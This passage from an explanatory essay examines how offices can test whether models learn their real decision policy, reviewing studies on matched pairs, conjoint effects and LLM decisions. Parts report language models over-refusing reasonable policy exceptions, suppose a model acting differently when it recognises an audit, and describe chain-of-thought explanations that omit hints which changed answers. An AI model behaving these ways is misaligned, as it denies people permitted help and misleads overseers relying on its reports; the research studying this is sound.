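To fix this, Bench-Capon generated new training cases in which every refused applicant failed exactly one condition, so that each condition was the only possible explanation for 200 refusals. The network with three intermediate layers never learned these cases properly, but the other two scored about 98% on new cases of this kind and still about 99% on the ordinary ones. Those two now applied the correct five-year age difference between men and women, although they approved both 15 years too early.

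The table gives the results of the replication in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, with ranges across the three types of network. The second column gives the expected number of training cases that only the distance condition can explain, calculated from the ranges of the facts.

| Training cases | Decided by distance alone | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on single-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
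|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 1 | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 22 | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 200 | 94–96% | 86–91% | 84–86% | 75–86% |
| 50,000 single-failure | about 4,200 | 99.0–99.6% | 97–99% | 97–99% | 96–97% |

Accuracy on the distance test rises with the number of training cases that distance alone decides, not with the total number. The networks trained on 2,400 well-chosen cases did better on both conditions than those trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. For an organisation that trains its own model, a few hundred near misses may help more than many thousands of routine files.

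The networks with the highest ordinary accuracy, 99.8%, scored only 60–67% on the two dedicated tests. Of the two sets of networks trained on 2,400 cases, one had an ordinary accuracy of 99% and the other 94–96%. An office choosing between them by ordinary accuracy alone would pick the first set, which ignores distance. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

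The single-failure column also shows that ignoring two of the six conditions doesn't account for all of the first networks' errors. A network that ignored two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would score 83%, because it would approve all 1,200 qualified applicants and reject 800 of the unqualified ones. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored only about 72%, so they must have applied the other four conditions imperfectly too.

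To test whether these small networks could represent conditions as awkward as age and distance, Steging and colleagues cut the rule down to those two and removed the irrelevant facts. After training on 50,000 cases, the networks scored at least 97% on both dedicated tests, even without single-failure training. Under the shorter rule, a network that ignored distance would lose almost 10 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, compared with a fraction of a point under the full rule.

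An organisation can't easily tell in advance whether its own files resemble the ordinary cases or the near misses. Bench-Capon thought people mostly apply for a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused might fail only one or two conditions. He warned against relying on this, because applicants might not know the rules.

Looking at the facts one at a time would not have solved the problem either. Bench-Capon also trained a network in reverse, from the decision to the facts, to see which facts went with approval. Marriage to the patient and presence in the UK stood out, but two of the irrelevant facts ranked above the applicant's sex, and distance was not among the top twelve. Distance counts in favour of half the applicants and against the other half, so on average it makes no difference. A regression on perfectly correct decisions would likewise give distance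 a weight near zero, unless the analyst thought to include the product of distance and type of patient.

### Dutch tort law

The benefit was fictional, so Steging and colleagues also used a real rule, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair damage they have caused. Their version has ten yes/no facts and therefore 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which cover practically all the possible ones, answered almost everything correctly. Networks trained on 500, which cover about a third, still scored 98–99% on an ordinary test.

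One of the law's conditions is that the act can be *imputed* to the person, either because it was their fault or because statute or common opinion makes them answerable for it. (The paper's formulas swap the names of this condition and unlawfulness, but the test set sizes show which is which.) In 16 of the 128 cases in the dedicated test set, the act can't be imputed to the person. On those 16, the networks with three intermediate layers gave an average output of 0.875, where 0 is correct and 1 means that the person must pay. Steging and colleagues read this as an error rate of 87.5%.

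They report 91.45% accuracy for the same networks on all 128 cases, which implies a lower figure. If all the mistakes fell on those 16 cases, the networks still got most of them wrong, about 68%. An office could not detect this from an accuracy of 98%. The 91% accuracy on the dedicated set is also less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored imputability altogether would score 87.5%.

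The number of useful training cases again explains the result. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training set with 250 no-duty cases contains about four of these. Ignoring imputability lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Another 56 cases fail only because the act was not unlawful, so the training set contains about 15 of them. The same calculation from reported accuracy gives an error rate of about 21% on those cases.

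In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues have since released datasets from both domains, so anyone can run these tests on newer models.

### The same mistake with sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found something very similar in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of the first one usually does follow, so word overlap is a good shortcut. It fails on pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT, then one of the best language models, was right on about 84% of ordinary pairs but wrong on most of the pairs written specifically so that the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Adding such pairs to the training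 data largely fixed the problem.

Later models with more extensive prior training did better. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced this advantage to the few counterexamples the ordinary training data happened to contain. When these were scarce, the models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Prior training therefore seems to reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs, but not to zero.

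### Training a language model on a firm's priorities

A modern language model already has a decision policy before an organisation trains it, so fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) has to change that policy. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski measured how far fine-tuning changes it when the target policy is a known formula.

They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, act as a manager who sets wages, prices or spending on social benefits. Each scenario offered between two and five options and stated in dollars what each would mean for shareholders, employees, customers and society. The formula for the best option was

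U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The W's are the gains of the four groups and the θ's are their weights, which add up to 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum.

Foster and Rawski chose three sets of weights: one for a firm that cares only about profit, one for a firm that values all four groups equally, and one for a non-profit. For each set, they fine-tuned a separate model on 10,000 scenarios. Each scenario came with two answers, one justifying the best option and one justifying a random alternative, and training made the first answer more likely and the second less likely. They then gave each model 1,000 new scenarios and estimated its weights from its choices, using a version of logistic regression that handles more than two options.

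The table shows the target and fitted weights in the order shareholders, employees, customers, society. The last three columns give the weight cosine with the target, calculated from the published weights, for a model without guidance, a model whose prompt described the firm and its strategy, and the fine-tuned model.

| Firm | Target weights | Fitted weights after fine-tuning | Cosine, no guidance | Cosine, prompt | Cosine, fine-tuned |
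|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.27, 0, 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| All groups equal | 0.25 each | 0.23, 0.29, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Non-profit | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.14, 0.24, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning brought the weights much closer to the target than the prompt did, but didn't fully match it. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the fitted weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the true ones, and they describe the support for this as mixed. The profit-only model should have given employees no weight but gave them 0.27, compared with 0.38 before fine-tuning, so part of the old policy seems to have remained after 10,000 examples.

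This error may matter less than it appears to. In a scenario about wages, every dollar that employees gain comes from shareholders. A manager who adds up the gains with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 will therefore choose the lowest wage, just as one who cares only about profit would. The same holds for spending on social benefits, where the fitted weight on society was practically zero. The two managers can choose differently only in the scenarios about price and quantity, roughly a third of the total. Few of the training examples may have contradicted a moderate concern for employees, just as few of Bench-Capon's contradicted a policy that ignored distance. A training set with more close decisions about price and quantity would test this explanation.

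### Decisions with and without reasons

Staff often record the reasons for their decisions, and an organisation can train a model on those reasons as well as on the decisions. In principle this could make up for a lack of near misses, because an explanation such as "she lives too far from the hospital" shows which fact about the applicant was decisive, while a bare refusal doesn't.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared the two kinds of training on cases where following a policy strictly might be unreasonable. In one scenario, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. In another, a friend has asked for flour that costs no more than $10, and the cheapest costs $10.01. Each of the ten scenarios had six versions that departed from the policy to different degrees.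 The researchers asked 303 Americans to decide one version of each scenario and explain their answers.

Most people would take back the torn shirt (72.7%) and buy the flour (92.3%), but language models without fine-tuning mostly refused. Prompting them to reason step by step or to apply an ethical theory helped little. GPT-4o's consequentialist justification for refusing to buy the flour was that spending the extra cent might upset the friend.

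The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers to one scenario at a time. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on yes/no answers | Trained on answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o results that models may need explicit training on how people decide as well as on what they decide. The Gemini results don't support this, because Gemini did slightly better with the plain answers. The Gemini comparison is also cleaner, because it used all ten scenarios and all 303 answers in both conditions. OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets, so the GPT-4o results come from 303 plain answers in each of four scenarios and 50 explained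 answers in each of five. GPT-4o's better results with a sixth of the examples suggest that explanations can be an efficient way to teach a policy, but they aren't evidence that explanations are necessary.

Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than chance would produce. About 50 people decided each version, so a model that matched the population's refusal rates exactly would still differ from the observed rates by about five points on average.

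The fine-tuned models also became more flexible in scenarios outside their training. After training on the explanations for one scenario, the average gap on the other nine was 23.6 points for GPT-4o models and 15.8 for Gemini models. A model could achieve some of this simply by refusing less often, so the researchers shuffled the six versions and compared the models' refusal rates with people's again. The fit was much worse, which suggests that the models had learned to respond to the size of the departure from the policy. This is stronger evidence of how much weight the models give that cue than a matching overall refusal rate would be.

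The standard in this experiment was what a group of lay people did, not a rule that generated their answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely. A bank may also not want its loan officers to be as forgiving as people on a survey site. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may start out less rigid.

### Offices without a written rule

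Bench-Capon could tell that his networks had missed two of the six conditions because he had written all six himself. He pointed out that without this knowledge, nobody could have said that the four they had found were incomplete. Few organisations have a rule that generates their decisions. Foster and Rawski likewise note that their method requires leaders who can state their priorities in advance, although priorities in real organisations often emerge from negotiation and dispute.

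An office therefore can't use these experiments to judge how well its own model has learned its policy. They show that a model can be highly accurate even if the rule it has learned is seriously incomplete, and that we should expect this when few cases depend on the missing condition alone.

An office can usually state a few of its conditions, such as a minimum age or a limit on missed payments, and it can build a separate test set for each. If a rule requires every condition to be met, as the hospital benefit does, the office only has to vary one condition among applicants who meet all the others, because the condition makes no difference for anyone else. In a points system like the loan office's, missed payments matter at many income levels, so the test set has to cover several of those levels.

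The office can also search its archive for applicants it refused for a single known reason. If it finds only three people refused solely for missed payments, a model's 99% agreement with the archived decisions is hardly any evidence that the model uses missed payments in its own decisions.

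## Experiments that change one fact at a time

If the archive contains only three people whom the office refused solely for missed payments, the office can create more test cases. It can take the file of someone with a clean record, add two missed payments, leave everything else unchanged and run the model on both versions. If the decision reliably changes, the missed payments caused the change.

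Past files may not show which facts affect a decision, because those facts are often correlated. People who miss payments may also have moved recently, earn less and write worse covering letters. A regression on past files can separate these cues only if someone has coded them and they don't overlap too much. If the office chooses which files contain missed payments, it can make them unrelated to everything else in the file, coded or not.

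Two files that differ in a single fact are a *matched pair*. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, language models rate invented candidates for 6,007 real job postings, with four pairs per posting. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. *Factorial vignettes* are invented cases in which several facts vary independently, and a full factorial design includes every combination.

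### Eight applicants

Suppose a file records only whether the applicant has a stable job, a clean payment record and savings. The office approves anyone with at least two of the three. The model approves anyone with a stable job and ignores the other two facts.

| Stable job | Clean record | Savings | Office | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | **approve** |
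| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |

They agree on six of the eight profiles. If the two disputed profiles make up 4% of real files, output agreement is 96%.

For each fact, the eight applicants form four pairs that differ only in that fact. Adding a stable job changes the office's decision in two of the four pairs, those where the applicants have a clean record or savings but not both. This raises the office's approval rate by 0.5, from one in four to three in four. Adding a clean record has the same effect, as does adding savings. For the model, adding a job changes the decision in all four pairs, and adding either of the other two facts changes it in none.

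| Effect on approval rate | Stable job | Clean record | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call such a number an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). The term comes from conjoint analysis, in which people judge options that each consist of several attributes. Written out,

AMCE = Σ w(z) · [P(yes | fact present, z) − P(yes | fact absent, z)]

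where z is one combination of the other facts and w(z) is its share of the cases. Here every combination has the same share.

The AMCE of a fact also depends on how common the other facts are. If 90% of applicants had a clean record and, independently, 90% had savings, a job would make a difference only for the 18% with exactly one of these. Its AMCE would fall from 0.5 to 0.18 although the office's policy was the same. The effects for staff and model are therefore comparable only if both decide the same mix of cases. A single matched pair can mislead for a similar reason. Someone who added savings to the file of an applicant with a job and a clean record would see no change in the decision and conclude that the office ignores savings.

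In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied this design on a much larger scale. They combined 10,800 invented profiles of freelance software developers with 16 project descriptions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the probability of hiring for each of the 172,800 combinations. Too little experience lowered the estimate by 22.5 percentage points, no reputation on the platform by 12, and clearly unsuitable skills by 7. Asking for less money than the client offered also lowered it, apparently because Gemini treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. No recruiters judged the same profiles, so the study describes Gemini's policy but doesn't show whether it matches that of human recruiters.

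### People and models on the same cases

In studies that give people and models the same cases, the models have often matched the direction of people's effects but not their size. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements with five language models, giving them the original respondents' demographic details and the profiles those respondents had seen. The models' average marginal component effects (AMCEs) usually had the same sign as the human ones, but their typical error was often above 0.05, which is about the median AMCE in well-known studies of this kind.

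None of the models reproduced individual people's choices well enough to meet Hung and colleagues' threshold, though it isn't clear that another person with the same demographic details would have met it either. All of the models passed a test of whether each attribute appeared about as often in the profiles they chose as in those people chose, but this test is very lenient. If an attribute has two equally common values, someone who ignores it will choose each value 50% of the time, while someone who decides by it alone will choose the preferred value only 75% of the time, because half the pairs don't differ on it. The distance between these policies is 0.18 on the measure used in the test, and the limit was 0.3, so the two would pass as matching.

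The largest set of human effects comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which 2.3 million people decided whom a driverless car should spare. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives a worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for youth as an example, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger character than the older one. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) estimated nine such effects for each of 75 model configurations and calculated the distance between each model's list and the human one. Larger models were closer, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. The distance also doesn't show which effects a model gets wrong, because an error of 0.3 on one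 fact gives the same distance as errors of 0.1 on all nine.

Pairs of cases that differ in only one fact can't show how a decider weighs that fact against another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and nine language models chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. In nine of the 14 choices they differed in only one of these, and the models mostly sided with the human majority when it was age or drinking. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also agreed with people in preferring the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed. But their choices no longer matched people's when age or drinking favoured the other patient, so they gave dependents a different weight than people did.

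The models were also far more uniform than people. People chose against their own majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models whose figures the study reports. An office that wants consistent decisions may welcome this, but the decisions of a model that always sides with the majority won't show which cases the office's staff find difficult.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) compares people and models on successive steps of the same decision. Two patients need the same kidney, and patient B has damaged their own health by smoking, drinking or taking drugs. The researchers tested 12 models in 19 configurations and took the human answers from an earlier study. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated such a patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Scores so close to the top of the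 scale leave little room to differ, but a hospital that asked only this question would conclude that the models judge patients as people do.

It would be wrong about the decision itself. In a related set of vignettes, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, who had no such history. Models that reason at length before answering chose patient A only 9.4% of the time, and other models did so 24.7% of the time. Most configurations nearly always left the choice to chance, but a few, such as Llama 4 Scout, almost always chose patient A. The average therefore doesn't describe any particular model that a hospital might buy.

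Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether patient B could have known about the health risks. This hardly changed people's answers. Among the models that don't reason at length, however, the share choosing patient A fell by about 25 percentage points, from 37.4% when patient B had known the risks to 12.6% when patient B had neither known them nor had easy access to the information.

An experiment in law found the opposite difference between people and a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran report that law students had responded the same way, while the judges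 had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. However, if each judge decided only one version, only about 15 saw each level of sympathy, so the margin of error on its effect could be as large as 35 percentage points.

### How far instructions move a model

An office can vary its instructions as well as the facts of a case. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) varied both in a simulated auction in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. In each of 60 rounds, a seller sets a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the item may be sold. The highest bidder then pays the reserve price or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater. The researchers compared human sellers with 40 simulated sellers for each model.

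| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |

People and models earned nearly equal profits, but they responded differently to the number of bidders, which varied at random. As it rose from four to ten, people raised their average reserve price to nearly 40, while the models' averages stayed between 20 and 26. In standard auction theory the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders, so the models were right to keep theirs steady. But they weren't particularly good sellers. With only one bidder, the seller can get no more than the reserve price, and GPT-4o set an average reserve price of 2 on a scale up to 100. A mistake like this barely affects average profit,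 because with several bidders the second-highest bid usually sets the price.

Telling the models to seek risk raised their reserve prices, while telling them to avoid it made little difference. Feng and colleagues also showed each simulated seller the first 30 rounds of a real person's decisions and asked it to continue in the same way. This halved the distance between the models' prices and people's prices, from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The models still varied their prices less than people did. A second task, ordering newspapers before knowing the demand, gave similar results.

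*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, March 2026) tests whether the vendor's training limits which recommendations a model can be brought to give. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Option A serves a legitimate business goal, and option B fits the aims vendors train their models for, such as safety and honesty. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep monitoring it or halt production. Each model answered 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' demands, looming bankruptcy and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that had preferred B switched to A in most of its answers.

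| Model | Chose B without pressure | Chose B under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before vendor training | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after vendor training | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

The table covers only the dilemmas in which a model initially preferred B. Park concludes that vendor training makes models much less able to change their recommendations. The reversal rates suggest this, but they depend heavily on how strongly each model preferred B at first. The untrained Llama chose B only 58% of the time, so a small shift could reverse its preference, and with 50 answers per condition some of its reversals are probably chance. On average, pressure moved GPT-5-mini by 26 percentage points and the untrained Llama by only 15.

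Park also calculates the smallest change in a model's answers that would produce a reversal. If the model chooses B with probability p, this is

−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

in units of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The result is 0.51 for p = 0.9 and 1.61 for p = 0.99, so near-certain answers are much harder to reverse. But the formula uses only the starting point. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku both started at 100%, and GPT-5-mini reversed 15 times as often. An office has to apply the pressure and see what happens.

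How often the models reversed also depended on the kind of dilemma. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Claude Haiku ever reversed on physical safety or honesty, but when the welfare of third parties was at stake, GPT-5-mini reversed in 78% of conditions and Claude Haiku in 11%. Llama ranked shareholders first among five groups in 69% of answers before vendor training and 28% after it, while the share ranking customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

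Park's experiment doesn't establish his claim that better prompting can't solve this problem. His prompts described a pressure on the firm but never stated the firm's policy. In the human rights court study, stating the policy changed the worst models' weights a lot. An office that needs a particular recommendation should therefore try a direct instruction before giving up on a model.

### Files that could never exist

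Brunswik would have objected to factorial vignettes. He wanted experimenters to use *representative design*, which means sampling cases from the environment in which people normally make judgements, with all its correlations. Factorial vignettes vary the cues independently, which produces odd files, such as an applicant with a surgeon's salary and no employment history. Staff may take such a file for a mistake, and a model may infer something from it that it would never infer from a real application. The concern is real, since the recruiters weighed cues differently in tidy profiles than in résumés.

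Hoffmann and colleagues accept some loss of realism in order to separate the cues, but they leave out impossible combinations, such as a freelancer with client ratings and no completed projects. Editing real files preserves more realism. The appeal in Posner and Saran's experiment, for example, was a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with changes only to the two facts under study, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains. The editor has to check that the rest of the file is consistent with each change. If the office adds two missed payments to a file in which the applicant's covering letter claims a spotless record, the applicant will also appear to have lied.

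The office can draw conclusions about its real files even if the cues in its experiment are independent. Once it knows both sides' decisions on all eight profiles, it can calculate how often they would agree on any mix of applicants. If the two disputed profiles grow from 4% of files to 20%, agreement will fall from 96% to 80%. This assumes that both sides treat an invented file as they would a real one with the same facts, so the office should include some unedited files as a check.

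### Tests and wording

A language model might recognise a vignette as a test and answer more carefully than usual. It might also have been trained on the original study, which is why Hung and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit. An office can write new cases so that the model can't rely on memory. To make the test less obvious, it can use its normal file format and put each version of a file in a separate conversation, so that the model never sees both.

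Anything that shifts both versions equally cancels out when they are compared. A model that is stricter with everyone during tests will still show the right difference between the two versions, unless it refuses nearly everyone. The comparison fails if the model infers what is being tested and treats that fact differently as a result. If it ignores names only when the files look like an audit for racial bias, the matched pairs will show no effect of names even though names affect its live decisions. Running some edited files through the normal workflow would make this less likely but can't rule it out.

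A model's decision can also depend on the wording of the prompt or how the options are presented. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an experiment in which the statement "Red is the best color in the world" influenced a model's answer to an unrelated question. *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* reports that models were much more susceptible than people to an option presented as the default. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank candidates instead of scoring them one by one, it relied more on both skills and socio-demographic characteristics.

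Researchers can separate the effect of a fact from the effect of its wording by paraphrasing each vignette several times and treating wording as another factor in the experiment. If missed payments lower the approval rate by about 0.3 in all of five wordings, the office can be fairly confident in that effect. If the estimate ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, much of it comes from the wording of the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues ran such a check because their models preferred a random choice, whereas models in the 2025 kidney study rarely chose to flip a coin. They replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance", and the preference remained, so the wording did not explain the difference. They suggest that the difference comes from the scenario, in which the patients are alike in every other respect.

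### What averages hide

A fact can have an average effect of zero and still decide many cases, as distance to the hospital did in Bench-Capon's invented benefit. Two facts *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Researchers can estimate the interaction directly by comparing the effect of distance for in-patients with its effect for out-patients.

In the hiring study, female and Arabic names had practically no average effect. For Arabic men, though, the effect varied slightly with the rest of the profile. An otherwise ideal candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower on the ten-point scale than one with a European name. The penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, so an inexperienced candidate with an Arabic name came out slightly ahead. The penalty for having no reputation on the platform was 0.068 points larger for Arabic men. Hoffmann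 and colleagues conclude that weak profiles hurt minority candidates more, but their results for inexperience and unsuitable skills are in the opposite direction. All these differences are tiny compared with the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience itself, but they could still matter in a ranking where many candidates are nearly tied.

Interactions take many more cases to estimate than single effects. Suppose the office collects 400 decisions, with approvals near 50% and each fact present in half the files. It estimates the effect of missed payments by comparing two groups of 200, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. To test whether the effect differs between people with and without savings, the office has to compare two effects, each estimated from two groups of 100, and the standard error doubles to 10 points. Matching the original precision would take 1,600 decisions.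 Models can easily make that many, but staff can't, so the office should choose in advance the few interactions it cares about most.

### A procedure for an office

1. Write down the target policy and the rival policies that seem plausible, such as "approves anyone with a stable job". List the facts that ought to matter and some that ought not to, such as the applicant's name or the order of the documents.
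2. Choose a few dozen real files that the model can't have seen, including borderline ones, and remove anything that identifies the applicants.
3. Edit the chosen facts independently of one another. Five yes/no facts give 32 versions of each file, so a random selection will usually do. Ask experienced staff to throw out versions that couldn't occur.
4. Apply the target policy and its rivals to the edited files, and add more of the files on which they disagree. In the example with eight applicants, these are people with nothing but a job, and people with a clean record and savings but no job. If the office and the model each apply their policy consistently, they will disagree on every one. Keep these files separate when estimating average effects, because they are not a balanced mix.
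5. Have several members of staff decide the files without seeing the model's answers. Nobody should see two versions of the same file close together, but each person should decide some files twice. Run the model with the exact prompt and settings that it will have in use, several times and in several wordings.
6. Compare approval rates first, then the average effect of each fact with its margin of error, then the chosen interactions and the disputed files. Judge the gap between staff and model against the gap between one member of staff and another.
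7. If the model's effects are wrong, state the policy in the prompt and test it again on files that played no part in writing the prompt. Park advises repeating such tests whenever the vendor updates the model, since an update can change which recommendations it will give.

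## Stated reasons compared with actual weights

Asking the staff and the model why they decided as they did would be much quicker than testing them on dozens of edited files. The staff already explain refusals in letters to applicants, and a language model will explain any decision on request. An office can rely on these explanations only if they match the weights behind the decisions. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people's own accounts match the weights they actually use.

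### What people know about their own weights

The usual test compares the weights people report with the weights fitted to their judgements, as Hoffman did with his two judges. Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) covered such comparisons.

Stated weights can correlate closely with fitted weights and yet contain errors that matter to applicants. Suppose a clerk's fitted weights are 60 for income, 30 for missed payments, 10 for length of employment and 0 for years at the current address. Asked to divide 100 points among the four, the clerk gives 40, 30, 20 and 10. The two lists have a correlation of 0.98, but the clerk understates the weight of income by a third and claims to consider years at the current address, which have no effect on the decisions.

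Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are largely unaware of the mental processes behind most of their choices. They proposed that people explain a choice by working out afterwards what probably caused it, much as an onlooker would. In an experiment published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

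People may know more than they can express in points, though. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, reported that people can pick out their own captured policy. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from descriptions of their own and other doctors' prescribing. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the policy fitted to their decisions. If the doctors just had a false picture of themselves, we would expect them to recognise the stated policy more easily, although a study of 32 people could miss a moderate difference.

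A mismatch between reported and fitted weights can also come from the researchers' estimates rather than from the judge. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) points out that researchers have to estimate both the policy behind the decisions and the policy the judge has in mind, and can get either wrong. For example, a regression on few cases estimates weights imprecisely, so even a clerk who reported exactly the right weights would not match the fitted ones perfectly. Rakow was responding to *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review by Newell and Shanks (2014) of claims about such influences.

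The best recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they make choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had chosen, for example by considering only the most important attribute. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to each person's choices.

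| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing would have identified the right method about 17% of the time. People therefore knew something about their method, but they reported their weights much more accurately, at least for homes. An office could probably learn more by asking its staff how much income matters than by asking in what order they consider the facts.

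To test whether people were merely inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for describing them accurately. The observers' reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at an average of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices did considerably better, which suggests they knew something the observers couldn't see. The result also surprised experts. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80.

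These conditions were better for accurate self-reports than those in most offices. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, listed the attributes for them and asked for their reports straight afterwards. The choices also concerned people's own tastes, which they had no obvious reason to misrepresent, whereas a loan officer may not want to admit to weighing an applicant's accent. Some people's reports were near perfect and others were worse than chance. Questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate, so an office can't identify its most self-aware clerks by asking them how well they know themselves.

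### Planting a hint

To test whether a language model explains its answers faithfully, researchers can ask it a question, then repeat the question with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to the prompt, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, that favoured certain answers. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

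Companies have since trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Chen and colleagues gave two such models six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

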